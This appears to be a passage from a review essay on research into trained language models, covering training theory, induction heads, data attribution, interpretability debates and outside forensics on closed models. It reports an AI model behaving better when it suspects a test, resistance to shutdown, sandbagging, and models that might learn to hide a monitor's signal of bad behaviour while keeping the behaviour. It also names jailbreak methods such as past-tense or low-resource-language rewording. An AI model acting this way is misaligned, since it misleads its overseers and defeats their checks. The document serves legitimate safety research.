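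Their title comes from film-making, where crews sometimes leave mistakes to fix in post-production. They see the same habit in AI. When the image generator DALL·E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This changed the pictures but left the model's bias in place. Safety training is often just as shallow, since people have got around it by putting a harmful request in the past tense or in a language with little training data.

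### Predicting, intervening and designing

Biderman and colleagues propose judging progress by whether researchers can predict a property of a model before its training ends, redirect a run that is going wrong, and eventually design a training procedure that reliably gives a model the properties they want. Each ability requires the one before it. Having all three would still not amount to a theory, because researchers can predict a property by fitting a curve to earlier runs without knowing what causes it.

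Prediction has advanced furthest. Developers can forecast a model's loss, its average error in predicting tokens, from its size and the amount of computation used to train it. Memorisation is harder to predict. The paper introducing Pythia, a suite of open models released with their training data and many checkpoints, predicted that models would be more likely to memorise text they saw late in training. Its experiments found no effect of order, but later studies with better methods did. Without training a large model, nobody can yet tell which passages it will memorise.

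Researchers have barely begun to design training so that it produces a chosen behaviour. For example, a developer might want an image generator to draw women in each profession at the rate given in American labour statistics. Matching that rate in the training pictures is not enough, and no known training method makes the generator's output match it.

One of the paper's strongest cases concerns neurons in image classifiers that respond mainly to one class of picture. These neurons seemed promising for understanding the network because they were easy to label, but later research found that they harmed its performance. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) followed the classifier ResNet-50 through its training. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data, then fell quickly in the earlier layers over the next few passes. Biderman and colleagues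 conclude that the selective neurons are a remnant of early training. Researchers can test whether the neurons help the finished network by switching them off, but they need checkpoints from training to explain why the neurons are there.

### Induction heads

The paper's example of success is the induction head, a copying component that researchers first found in finished models. By analysing very small transformers, they found that this copying takes two attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Suppose a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and now reaches "Mrs" again. A head in an earlier layer has already marked each token with the one before it, so "Dursley" carries the information that it followed "Mrs". The induction head, in a later layer, uses this information to attend to "Dursley" and raise its logit. The same rule works for random tokens, so it isn't a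 memorised list of common phrases.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then watched these heads form in 34 transformers. They wanted to know whether induction heads explain in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured this improvement as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, then stayed there. Loss is a logarithm, so a difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed during the same period. Models with only one layer, in which one head can't use another's output, showed neither induction heads nor the rise in in-context learning.

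The errors changed in the expected way too. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs". The decline is more telling than the improvement, since getting better at English in general would not explain it.

Still, two things that appear together may have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would make several mechanisms possible at once. They therefore changed the architecture. An attention head finds tokens by their "keys", and the new design let each key include part of the previous token's key:

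$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $k_j$ is the ordinary key of token $j$, and training sets the mixing weight $\sigma(\alpha)$, which lies between 0 and 1. With this change, an induction head needs only one layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and larger models acquired it earlier than before.

The strongest evidence came from ablation. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning disappeared when the researchers removed the induction heads. They had no such ablations for their largest models, and only 15 points in training for each, so the evidence for those models is correlational.

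*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced a minimal transformer to 19 numbers, three of which together make up an induction head. Training only those three produced the head just as well and slightly sooner. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) cut the direct link between first-layer heads and the output at successive checkpoints. Those heads helped with predictions early in training, but by the end, cutting this link reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that models rely less on induction heads once they have memorised a task. A researcher with only the last checkpoint could therefore underestimate what the heads did earlier.

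Studying a mechanism as it forms also provides a control that a single finished model can't. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes a search for attention heads that help a small Pythia model tell the senses of a word apart, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Two of the four heads in one layer began to attend to the disambiguating word at about the time the model began to distinguish the senses. Ablating the heads made no difference before that point and impaired the ability afterwards. If ablation had only damaged the model generally, one might have expected harm at the early checkpoints too. However, ablation did not eliminate the ability, and in larger models other heads could often do the same work.

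### Checkpoints and a model's awareness of being tested

Companies can make such comparisons on their own assistants. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, published in 2025, reports that the model remarked increasingly often during training that it seemed to be in a test. Models that make such remarks rarely go on to misbehave, so the tests might make the model look better behaved than it is in ordinary use. Researchers can allow for the remarks, but a model might also suspect a test without saying so.

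The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one snapshot from post-training and checked that it worked about as well on other snapshots. They then compared each feature's average activation in an early snapshot and in the final model. On invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, a feature for fake or suspicious content increased the most. Features for fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety had some of the largest increases on other tests of misalignment. Average activations changed little on ordinary pretraining documents.

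For the invented scenarios, the investigators measured the features only while the model read the prompt, so the model's own remarks can't have caused the rise. However, these scenarios closely resembled ones that Anthropic had used in training, so the model may have learned to recognise that kind of scenario more than tests in general.

Next they steered the model away from the idea that its situation was unreal. Without steering, its responses expressed suspicion in more than 80 of 100 scenarios, and it misbehaved in none. Every direction they tried reduced the suspicion, and the most effective ones raised misbehaviour to 8 or 9 per cent. Steering with ten random features at the same strength caused no misbehaviour, so damage from steering is unlikely to explain the increase. The effect depended on the test, and misbehaviour stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime.

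The earlier snapshot makes the experiment informative about training. Under the same steering, it misbehaved more than the final model, and in some cases more than Claude Sonnet 4, whose rate was about 11 per cent. If greater awareness of tests were the only change, suppressing it should have made the two snapshots behave about equally badly. Anthropic concludes that awareness accounts for part of the improvement and that the model's behaviour also improved independently. However, steering removed nearly all voiced suspicion from the early snapshot but not from the final model, so some of the remaining difference may come from awareness that the steering failed to suppress.

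Two snapshots also can't show which part of post-training strengthened the features. The trend has continued with Claude Sonnet 5, in which Anthropic's 2026 assessment found significantly more voiced suspicion than in earlier models, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

### Two questions about one training example

Data attribution means tracing a behaviour to particular training examples. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse two questions. The first is how the model would change, on average, if developers retrained it without an example. The second is how that example affected this particular run, with its own starting weights and order of data.

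A toy model shows how far the answers can differ. Suppose the model is a single number, its probability of writing "underscore", which starts at 0. Each training document moves the probability halfway towards 1 if it contains the word, and halfway towards 0 if it doesn't. Training uses document A, which contains the word, then B, which doesn't, then C, an exact copy of A. The probability goes to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.625.

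| Documents used | Result in this order | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.625 | 0.583 |
| B and C | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| A and B | 0.250 | 0.375 |

In this run, leaving out A would lower the result by 0.125 and leaving out C would lower it by 0.375, although the two texts are identical. A's effect is smaller because B halved it and C then halved what was left. If the order were random, leaving out either copy would lower the result by 0.21 on average. A developer deciding whether to keep a document for the next model needs that average, but explaining why this model overuses the word requires the figures for this run.

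Biderman and colleagues say that later data have more influence, as in the toy model, but the pattern can be less simple in real training. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) estimated how the influence of data varied over the training of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. Influence was high for a very short time at the start, low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end. An early document about quantum computing would also lose influence if many similar ones followed it.

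Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, answer the question about the particular run. They give every example a weight of 1 and calculate how the model's output $f$ would respond to a small change in each weight $w_i$, following the effect through every step of training. The prediction for removing a set of examples $S$ is then

$$f_{\text{without } S} \approx f - \sum_{i \in S} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}.$$

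*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that a single calculation covers every possible set of removed data. The formula assumes that effects add up, which fails when too much data is removed. In the toy model, it correctly predicts the result of removing A or C alone. For removing both, it predicts $0.625 - 0.125 - 0.375 = 0.125$, but a model trained only on B would stay at 0.

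To test the method, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1 per cent of the data and retrained with everything else held fixed. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned on instructions, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.97. Two established methods did no better than guessing. The test put the older methods at a disadvantage, since, according to Ilyas and Engstrom, earlier work could only predict the average over many runs. The new method was also less accurate when they removed larger shares of the data. Its main obstacle is that explaining each output takes three to five times as much compute as the training run, which is practical for a short fine-tuning but not for pretraining a large model.

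Researchers also have to decide which effect of a training example to measure. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an image classifier simple enough for them to calculate influence exactly. Ranking the training examples by their effect on the loss gave a very different order from ranking them by their effect on a logit. Two attribution methods can therefore disagree even when both are accurate. To trace "underscore" to particular documents, a researcher would first have to choose between measuring their effect on the logit of that word and their effect on the loss on a whole abstract.

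In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training material, which complicates attribution. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) notes that existing methods for a single run treat the later data as fixed. If a rewarded answer about goblins made later answers about goblins more likely, deleting only the first answer from the record would understate its effect.

Much practical tracing uses simpler methods. OLMoTrace, a tool for OLMo models, looks for passages that an output shares with the training data, which Barez and colleagues describe as verbatim attribution. A match identifies only a possible source, as with the Elias stories.

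### Reading preference data before training

Developers can also examine the data before the model learns from them. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) did this with Dolci, the open post-training data of Olmo 3. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's example answers and trained a sparse autoencoder on the resulting model. They then examined Dolci's pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

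1. They recorded which features were active in each answer and grouped features that tend to occur together.
2. They sorted the pairs by the concepts in either answer, ignoring which answer was the chosen one.
3. Within each group of pairs, they measured how much more often a concept appeared in chosen answers than in rejected ones, and subtracted the same figure for the rest of the data.

The subtraction matters because chosen answers may be longer, which would make many features look as if the data rewarded them. Comparing both answers in each pair also avoids the problem with Hamilton and Mimno's counts, which covered only the accepted answers.

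Bhalla and colleagues compared the model's answers before and after DPO training. The predictions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in how much the groups of features had changed. A second version of the method looked for concepts rewarded only on certain kinds of prompt, and its predictions accounted for 58 per cent. These kinds of prompt often made up about 0.1 per cent of the data. Both checks used prompts from Dolci, so the model's answers to other requests may be less predictable.

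Some of the predicted changes were unwelcome. In some preference pairs, the chosen answer complied with an unsafe request, and after training the model complied with harmful requests more often on standard tests. The same happened with the other trained models, which had up to 70 billion parameters. Preference training also made Llama more flattering towards speculative physics and more likely to give links to resources on sensitive topics, and nearly all of those links were invented.

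Changing what the model learned proved harder than predicting it. The most consistent remedy for the weakened safeguards was to change the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s_u(x,y)$$

Here $s_u$ measures how strongly answer $y$ to prompt $x$ expresses the unwanted concept, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. The correction raised refusals of harmful requests while keeping much of the accuracy gain from DPO. The best intervention brought a statistically reliable improvement on only one of four narrower behaviours, the invented links. Filtering out examples of questionable fan fiction did not stop the model from writing more of it, perhaps because related examples remained. Attempts to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, usually reduced others as well.

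This is good prediction and partial intervention by the standard of Biderman and colleagues. It also depends on post-hoc analysis, because the concepts come from an autoencoder trained on a model that had already finished fine-tuning on example answers.

### Replies to the position paper

Biderman and colleagues discuss four objections. The first, held by some engineers, is that experiments and benchmarks are enough as long as systems keep improving. Biderman and colleagues answer that success at one scale gives little guidance at the next. They answer the second, that neural networks are too complex for theory, by arguing that scaling laws are useful even though they are approximate. They answer the third, that networks are too random, by arguing that physicists have good statistical theories of random processes. The fourth is that AI systems will do the research, so people will not have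 to understand the results. Biderman and colleagues fear that this would only speed up the production of models whose failures nobody understands.

The last objection comes from safety researchers who say they can't wait for a theory while companies are releasing models. The paper accepts that short-term safeguards are often necessary, but calls many recurring failures, including jailbreaks, a direct result of fixing models after training. That claim goes further than the evidence, which shows that current safeguards are brittle but not that different pretraining would have prevented the failures.

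The list omits a more practical objection, which also came up in the Newformer example. Most researchers can't afford to retrain a large model, and the companies with the most capable assistants rarely release their data or checkpoints, so outsiders usually can't study how those models were trained.

Open suites such as Pythia and OLMo are the obvious place to study training, provided that the results carry over to larger models. Some encouraging evidence comes from Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order but from different random starting weights. Trott reports that versions of the larger models become alike earlier, and to a greater extent, than versions of the smaller ones. Findings about one large model may therefore hold for other versions of it, but the smallest models, which take the least compute to study, are a less reliable guide. These results don't show what happened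 when a particular commercial assistant was trained.

Trott agrees with the position paper but argues for pluralism, saying the field is too young for researchers to be confident about the right level of analysis.

### Where the approaches compete

The two approaches compete most directly as ways to find out where a behaviour came from. A controlled retraining can usually identify the source, which word counts and interventions on the final weights can't do. The goblin reward and the sycophantic update to GPT-4o remained partly unexplained because OpenAI reported no such experiment.

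The objection that post-hoc work describes only one set of weights is weaker, because researchers can repeat an analysis on other finished models. Vetter and colleagues did this and found similar persona features in four of them. That is evidence of a general pattern, even without an explanation of how it arises.

Even with a theory of training, decisions about a particular model would still require testing it. An auditor deciding whether an assistant is safe to release needs to know what that model does, including anything the theory failed to predict. Training records can still change how the auditor interprets the tests. Without the early snapshot, Anthropic would have had much less reason to think that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour was more than a response to being tested.

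Much of the work on training also relies on analysing finished models, so the two approaches are less distinct than they sound. Each checkpoint is itself a finished model, and following a mechanism through training means repeating a post-hoc analysis many times. Researchers also have to know which mechanism to follow. The jump in in-context learning shows up as a small bump in the loss curve, and Olsson and colleagues could connect it with induction heads because earlier work on finished models had already described them.

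## How the research is organised

Olsson and colleagues could draw on earlier work about induction heads because much of it came from their own group at Anthropic. Most research on trained models is less connected. The field has no single name, society or conference, and two teams may study the same behaviour under different names.

### The names in use

The term "model diffing" dates from a 2019 post about Chris Olah's views and became popular through a 2024 note on crosscoders from Anthropic, where Olah now leads interpretability research. Some researchers use the term only for changes that fine-tuning makes inside a model. Others, such as Kempf and colleagues, also use it for comparisons of models' outputs.

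"Model biology" is a broader term, which Google DeepMind uses for the study of whatever drives a model's behaviour, in a single incident or across many inputs. Anthropic had earlier used "biology" in the title of its study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, compared training to evolution because both make many small improvements with no pressure for the result to be something people can understand.

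"Alignment auditing" has the narrower purpose of finding out whether a model has aims its developers didn't want. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic popularised the term with their auditing game. "Machine behaviour", the name Rahwan and colleagues proposed in 2019, covers far more than generative models. The complex-systems proposal of Holtzman and colleagues never got a short name.

Elliott, in *Generative AI Archaeology*, coined a name for people who uncover facts about models from outside. Finlayson (2026), in *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, calls similar work "language model forensics", which includes identifying a model by its output and recovering a hidden prompt. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* used nearly the same phrase for working out why a model did something harmful, so a search for "model forensics" will return work on two different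 subjects.

These labels also overlap. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) divides the field into research agendas, with black-box and white-box work in separate branches. It lists Anthropic's auditing game under pragmatic interpretability, but lists the company's later paper on agents that play the same game under "Various Redteams", among attempts to make models misbehave. A reader interested in auditing would have to look in both places.

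### Counting the researchers

Arb Research also estimates how many full-time equivalents work on many of the agendas in its review (two people who each work half-time on a subject count as one). Its entry on *Model diffing* gives 10 to 30, and its entry on *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) gives 30 to 60. The review puts "iterative alignment", which includes the ordinary post-training work of most AI companies, at more than 500 "in some sense".

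The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and relied on public information. They collected over 3,000 links, had language models do a first sort, and asked 50 specialists to check the parts they knew. They published how they found and classified papers, but not how they used those papers to estimate numbers of people, so the ranges are best read as informed guesses.

There are other reasons to treat the figures as rough. The names under pragmatic interpretability include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, neither of whom does this work full time. Nanda appears under both headings, so adding the ranges would count some people twice. A reader from AE Studio also found errors in the entry on the company's work. It gave three papers titles that didn't exist, although the links led to real work, and it cited a critique that was apparently invented.

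Nanda co-wrote four of the seven listed papers on model diffing, and Minder and Dumas co-wrote three of those four. Research on model diffing could slow noticeably if a few people moved to other topics.

In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, the company's chief executive, Eric Ho, guesses that fewer than 150 people in the world do interpretability research full time. Goodfire sells interpretability, and Ho was arguing that the field deserved more investment. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, said the field had grown from a handful of people to "potentially hundreds" in five years. Both estimates could be right if many of those hundreds are students or work on it part time.

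None of these estimates covers post-hoc analysis as a whole. Arb Research searched for papers that mention terms such as "AI safety", which would miss many linguists and literary scholars who study chatbots' prose. Its review also stops at the end of November 2025, before Diff Mining and the comparison of Llama with Qwen appeared. Arb estimates that AI safety research is growing by about 20 per cent a year. At that rate, 10 to 30 people would become 12 to 36 a year later, a small change compared with the width of the range.

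### Workshops

Researchers in the field often meet at workshops attached to the large machine-learning conferences. The first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, at ICML 2024, received more than 140 papers. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that over 600 people attended the second, at NeurIPS 2025. The third was scheduled for Seoul in July 2026, according to *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026). It accepts papers that are also under review elsewhere, so it serves more as a meeting place than a publication venue.

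The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) called for research that helps people use a network's internal states to understand it. A purely behavioural study, such as the count of lighthouse stories, would not obviously qualify. The organisers of the INTERPLAY workshop (2025) complained that separate communities study behaviour and internals in isolation, and brought the two together in Montréal in October 2025. *1st Workshop on the Interplay of Model Behavior and Model Internals* (2025) includes the question of where behavioural and internal evaluations disagree, and why. The *Call for Papers* (2025) also set up a "Lessons Learned" track for negative or inconclusive experiments. This is particularly useful for research on internals, where a plausible feature that fails a test can easily go unpublished.

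Researchers who trace behaviour to its causes in training have had their own meeting. *Attributing Model Behavior at Scale (ATTRIB)*, by Nguyen, Malladi and colleagues, defined the meeting's subject as relating a model's behaviour to the data, algorithms and other choices that produced it. Two of the organisers, Ilyas and Engstrom, went on to develop MAGIC. The communities do overlap, since the 2024 programme included a paper by Nanda and others on whether models know which people and places they have information about. Another paper was about how to attribute behaviour to training data when only the final model is available, as is usual for outsiders.

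BlackboxNLP (2025), the oldest of these meetings, comes from computational linguistics. Its eighth edition, held in Suzhou in November 2025, covered subjects from memorisation to whether an explanation is faithful to the model. The Actionable Interpretability workshop (2025), at ICML, invited direct comparisons between interpretability and simpler techniques such as prompting and fine-tuning.

### Companies, institutes and shared tools

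The affiliations listed in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) give a fair picture of who studies model internals. They include Anthropic and Google DeepMind, universities such as Harvard and MIT, and nonprofits such as Apollo Research, EleutherAI and FAR AI. Studies of output alone, which can be cheap to run, often come from universities. Examples are the lighthouse study from Cornell and Dunlap's dissertation from Berkeley.

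The companies spread the work over several teams. Arb Research lists separate groups at Anthropic for interpretability, alignment evaluations and "model psychiatry", the last led by Jack Lindsey. Google DeepMind set up a subteam to make its models safer in production by using their internals.

Governments have begun to develop the same skills. The UK's AI Security Institute has studied whether access to a model's internals helps to detect sandbagging. Joseph Bloom, the first author of the institute's published update on that work, had earlier been one of Sharkey's co-authors, listed under Decode Research. People move easily between these institutions, which probably spreads methods as much as the workshops do.

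Many newcomers enter the field through fellowships, in which an experienced researcher supervises a short project. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, is also listed as an affiliation in Sharkey and colleagues' paper, and Goodfire has started its own fellowship. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people are likely to complete an AI safety fellowship in 2026. Even if only a few per cent of them study trained models, they could outnumber the people Arb Research counted under model diffing.

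Free tools let these newcomers start quickly. Anthropic has released its automated tester Petri and its circuit-tracing software, and other researchers have published an open replication of its crosscoder work. Researchers also share model organisms. For example, Diff Mining, SVD rank truncation and introspection adapters have all been tested on the version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 false beliefs about reward models. Using the same model makes the results easier to compare, but any quirk of the model can affect all of them.

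### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

At the Actionable Interpretability workshop, someone asked the panel how to interest other fields in interpretability when outsiders often see little use for it. *Is interpretability for control or for science* reports that one panellist replied, half-jokingly, that there was no need to convince anyone to join. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives a better answer, with examples of interpretability helping to improve models. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for explaining image classifiers to find a more accurate one, and the discovery of induction heads later led to better state-space models.

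Those successes made models more capable, but safety researchers want a different kind of usefulness, and in December 2025 they began to argue openly about how to get it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Nanda's team no longer aimed to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). It then chooses a "proxy task", a measurable version of the problem on a current model, and tries the simplest methods first. For instance, to prepare for future models that behave well only when tested, researchers could try to suppress a current model's awareness of tests.

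The change came partly from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which it spent much of 2024 working on. It had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed activations with a given number of features. The error fell, but nobody knew how useful that improvement was. The researchers eventually tested a practical prediction, that a probe built from a few autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, and found it mostly false. They still consider autoencoders a powerful way to find things nobody thought to look for, but no longer think the method justifies so much of the field's effort.

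Google DeepMind also cites the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that audit, the best direction for suppressing the model's awareness of being tested came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and years of work on autoencoders had not produced a better one.

The team also sees more general obstacles to full understanding. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the experiment understates what the disabled part normally does. Most methods explain how a model chooses one token, but an agent may produce thousands of tokens and use several tools before it does anything worrying. Nanda had once hoped for much more. He told 80,000 Hours that he had worked out from a small network's weights that it did a type of addition using Fourier transforms, and that it had seemed possible to take such work very far. He now thinks interpretability is very likely to be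 of medium importance, whereas he used to see a small chance that it would be enormously important.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which gives only his own views. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information and may mislead, whereas a proper debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. That advantage would matter most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as they might for a model that is scheming. Gao also argues that if people know why a method works now, it is more likely to keep working on future systems, or at least to give some warning before it fails.

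Gao offers some evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers explained how a language model performs one simple grammatical task with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which have 64 channels each and over 1,500 in all. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. To check such a circuit, the group replaces everything outside it with average values and tests whether the behaviour remains. But the comparison is partly between two kinds of model, because the group trained new models from scratch to have simpler connections, whereas the 2022 work explained an existing one. Gao thinks the techniques can probably be extended to existing models, but no one has done so yet.

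Gao admits that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding, but he thinks this leaves the field plenty of room to measure improvement. One reader of his post doubted that the goal was attainable, because being certain of any answer about a model would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it. The reader added that if Gao would settle for good but incomplete explanations, it was unclear why the work should not be called pragmatic.

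Another reader objected that many of the pragmatic side's methods find a signal of bad behaviour, and that developers will be tempted to train models until the signal goes away. A model could then learn to suppress the signal but keep the behaviour. Deeper understanding might help developers fix the cause instead, and might be harder for a model to evade.

The camps are closer in practice than their names suggest. Google DeepMind calls ambitious reverse-engineering one reasonable bet among several, and the first of Gao's critics wanted most of its projects to continue. They disagree mainly about how to judge the work. Nanda's team would judge even the most ambitious project by what it lets people do, while Gao wants the field to reward more rigorous explanations before they have a use. For assessing commercial models now, the pragmatic approach has the better record, but mostly on behaviours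 that investigators already suspected. That record can't be used to tell whether the same methods will work on systems that are better at concealment.

### Who can study what

Even a model's owners don't always study its internals. When Nanda's team investigated Gemini's resistance to shutdown, it didn't use white-box methods because they required a lot of resources on so large a model. An outsider with access to Gemini could have run much the same investigation.

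Other evidence is usually available only inside the company that trained the model. Google DeepMind searched the transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning for odd behaviour using language models, which found unusual displays of emotion and signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. Transcripts are useful for this because almost any behaviour that the training reinforced must have appeared in some of them. Researchers outside Google can't repeat the search unless the company shares the transcripts.

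| What the developer has released | Example | Who can examine the weights | Can outsiders repeat an old result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, data and checkpoints | Olmo 3 | Anyone with the hardware | Yes, and they can look for its source in training |
| Weights only | Qwen3 | Anyone with the hardware | Yes |
| A hosted service | Gemini 2.5 Pro | The developer | Only while that version stays available |
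| A hosted service, since withdrawn | Early versions of GPT-3 | The developer, if it kept them | No |
| Nothing beyond a description | DeepMind's Gopher | The developer | No |

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) lists the language model Gopher as an example of a fully closed system and warns that companies can pick flattering samples to show the public. At the open end of the range, Arb Research observes that Chinese companies mostly publish weights but keep the data private.

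*Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) points out that the most powerful models are usually available only as hosted services. Outside researchers who study model internals therefore tend to work on somewhat weaker models than the ones that matter most to the public. Only the companies that host the stronger models can check directly whether the findings carry over.

Still, outsiders can learn a surprising amount about a closed model. Elliott's survey, a blog post for the 2026 ICLR conference, reviews five types of finding and what happened to them afterwards. Some people made their discoveries when they happened to notice a public model behaving unexpectedly. Others used jailbreaks, debuggers, or the mathematics that all such models share.

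The mathematical route can be quite simple. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of $d$ activations, $h$, by a fixed matrix $W$ to get one logit for each of the $v$ tokens in its vocabulary:

$$\ell = Wh$$

Since $d$ is usually far smaller than $v$, most combinations of logits cannot occur. Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens and one activation, with $W = (2, 1, -1)^T$. If the activation is 2 on one prompt and −1 on another, the logits are $(4, 2, -2)$ and $(-2, -1, 1)$. Every prompt gives a multiple of $(2, 1, -1)$, so an outsider can tell that $d$ is 1 without seeing the weights. For a real model, the outsider collects logits from more and more prompts until each new list is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of lists needed is $d$, or possibly one more if the service returns probabilities, which determine the logits only up to an added constant.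 The set of possible lists also differs from model to model, so it can be used to identify the model.

Findings about a model's behaviour are more fragile when the developer can change the model without notice. *′ petertodd’’s last stand* describes a version of GPT-3 that, in early 2023, answered with an insult every time someone asked it to repeat an odd string. The researcher concluded that the model could not repeat it. By the end of the year, the model repeated the string about 97 per cent of the time and gave the insult about 3 per cent of the time. OpenAI may have trained the model further in the meantime, but the researcher had no way to find out.
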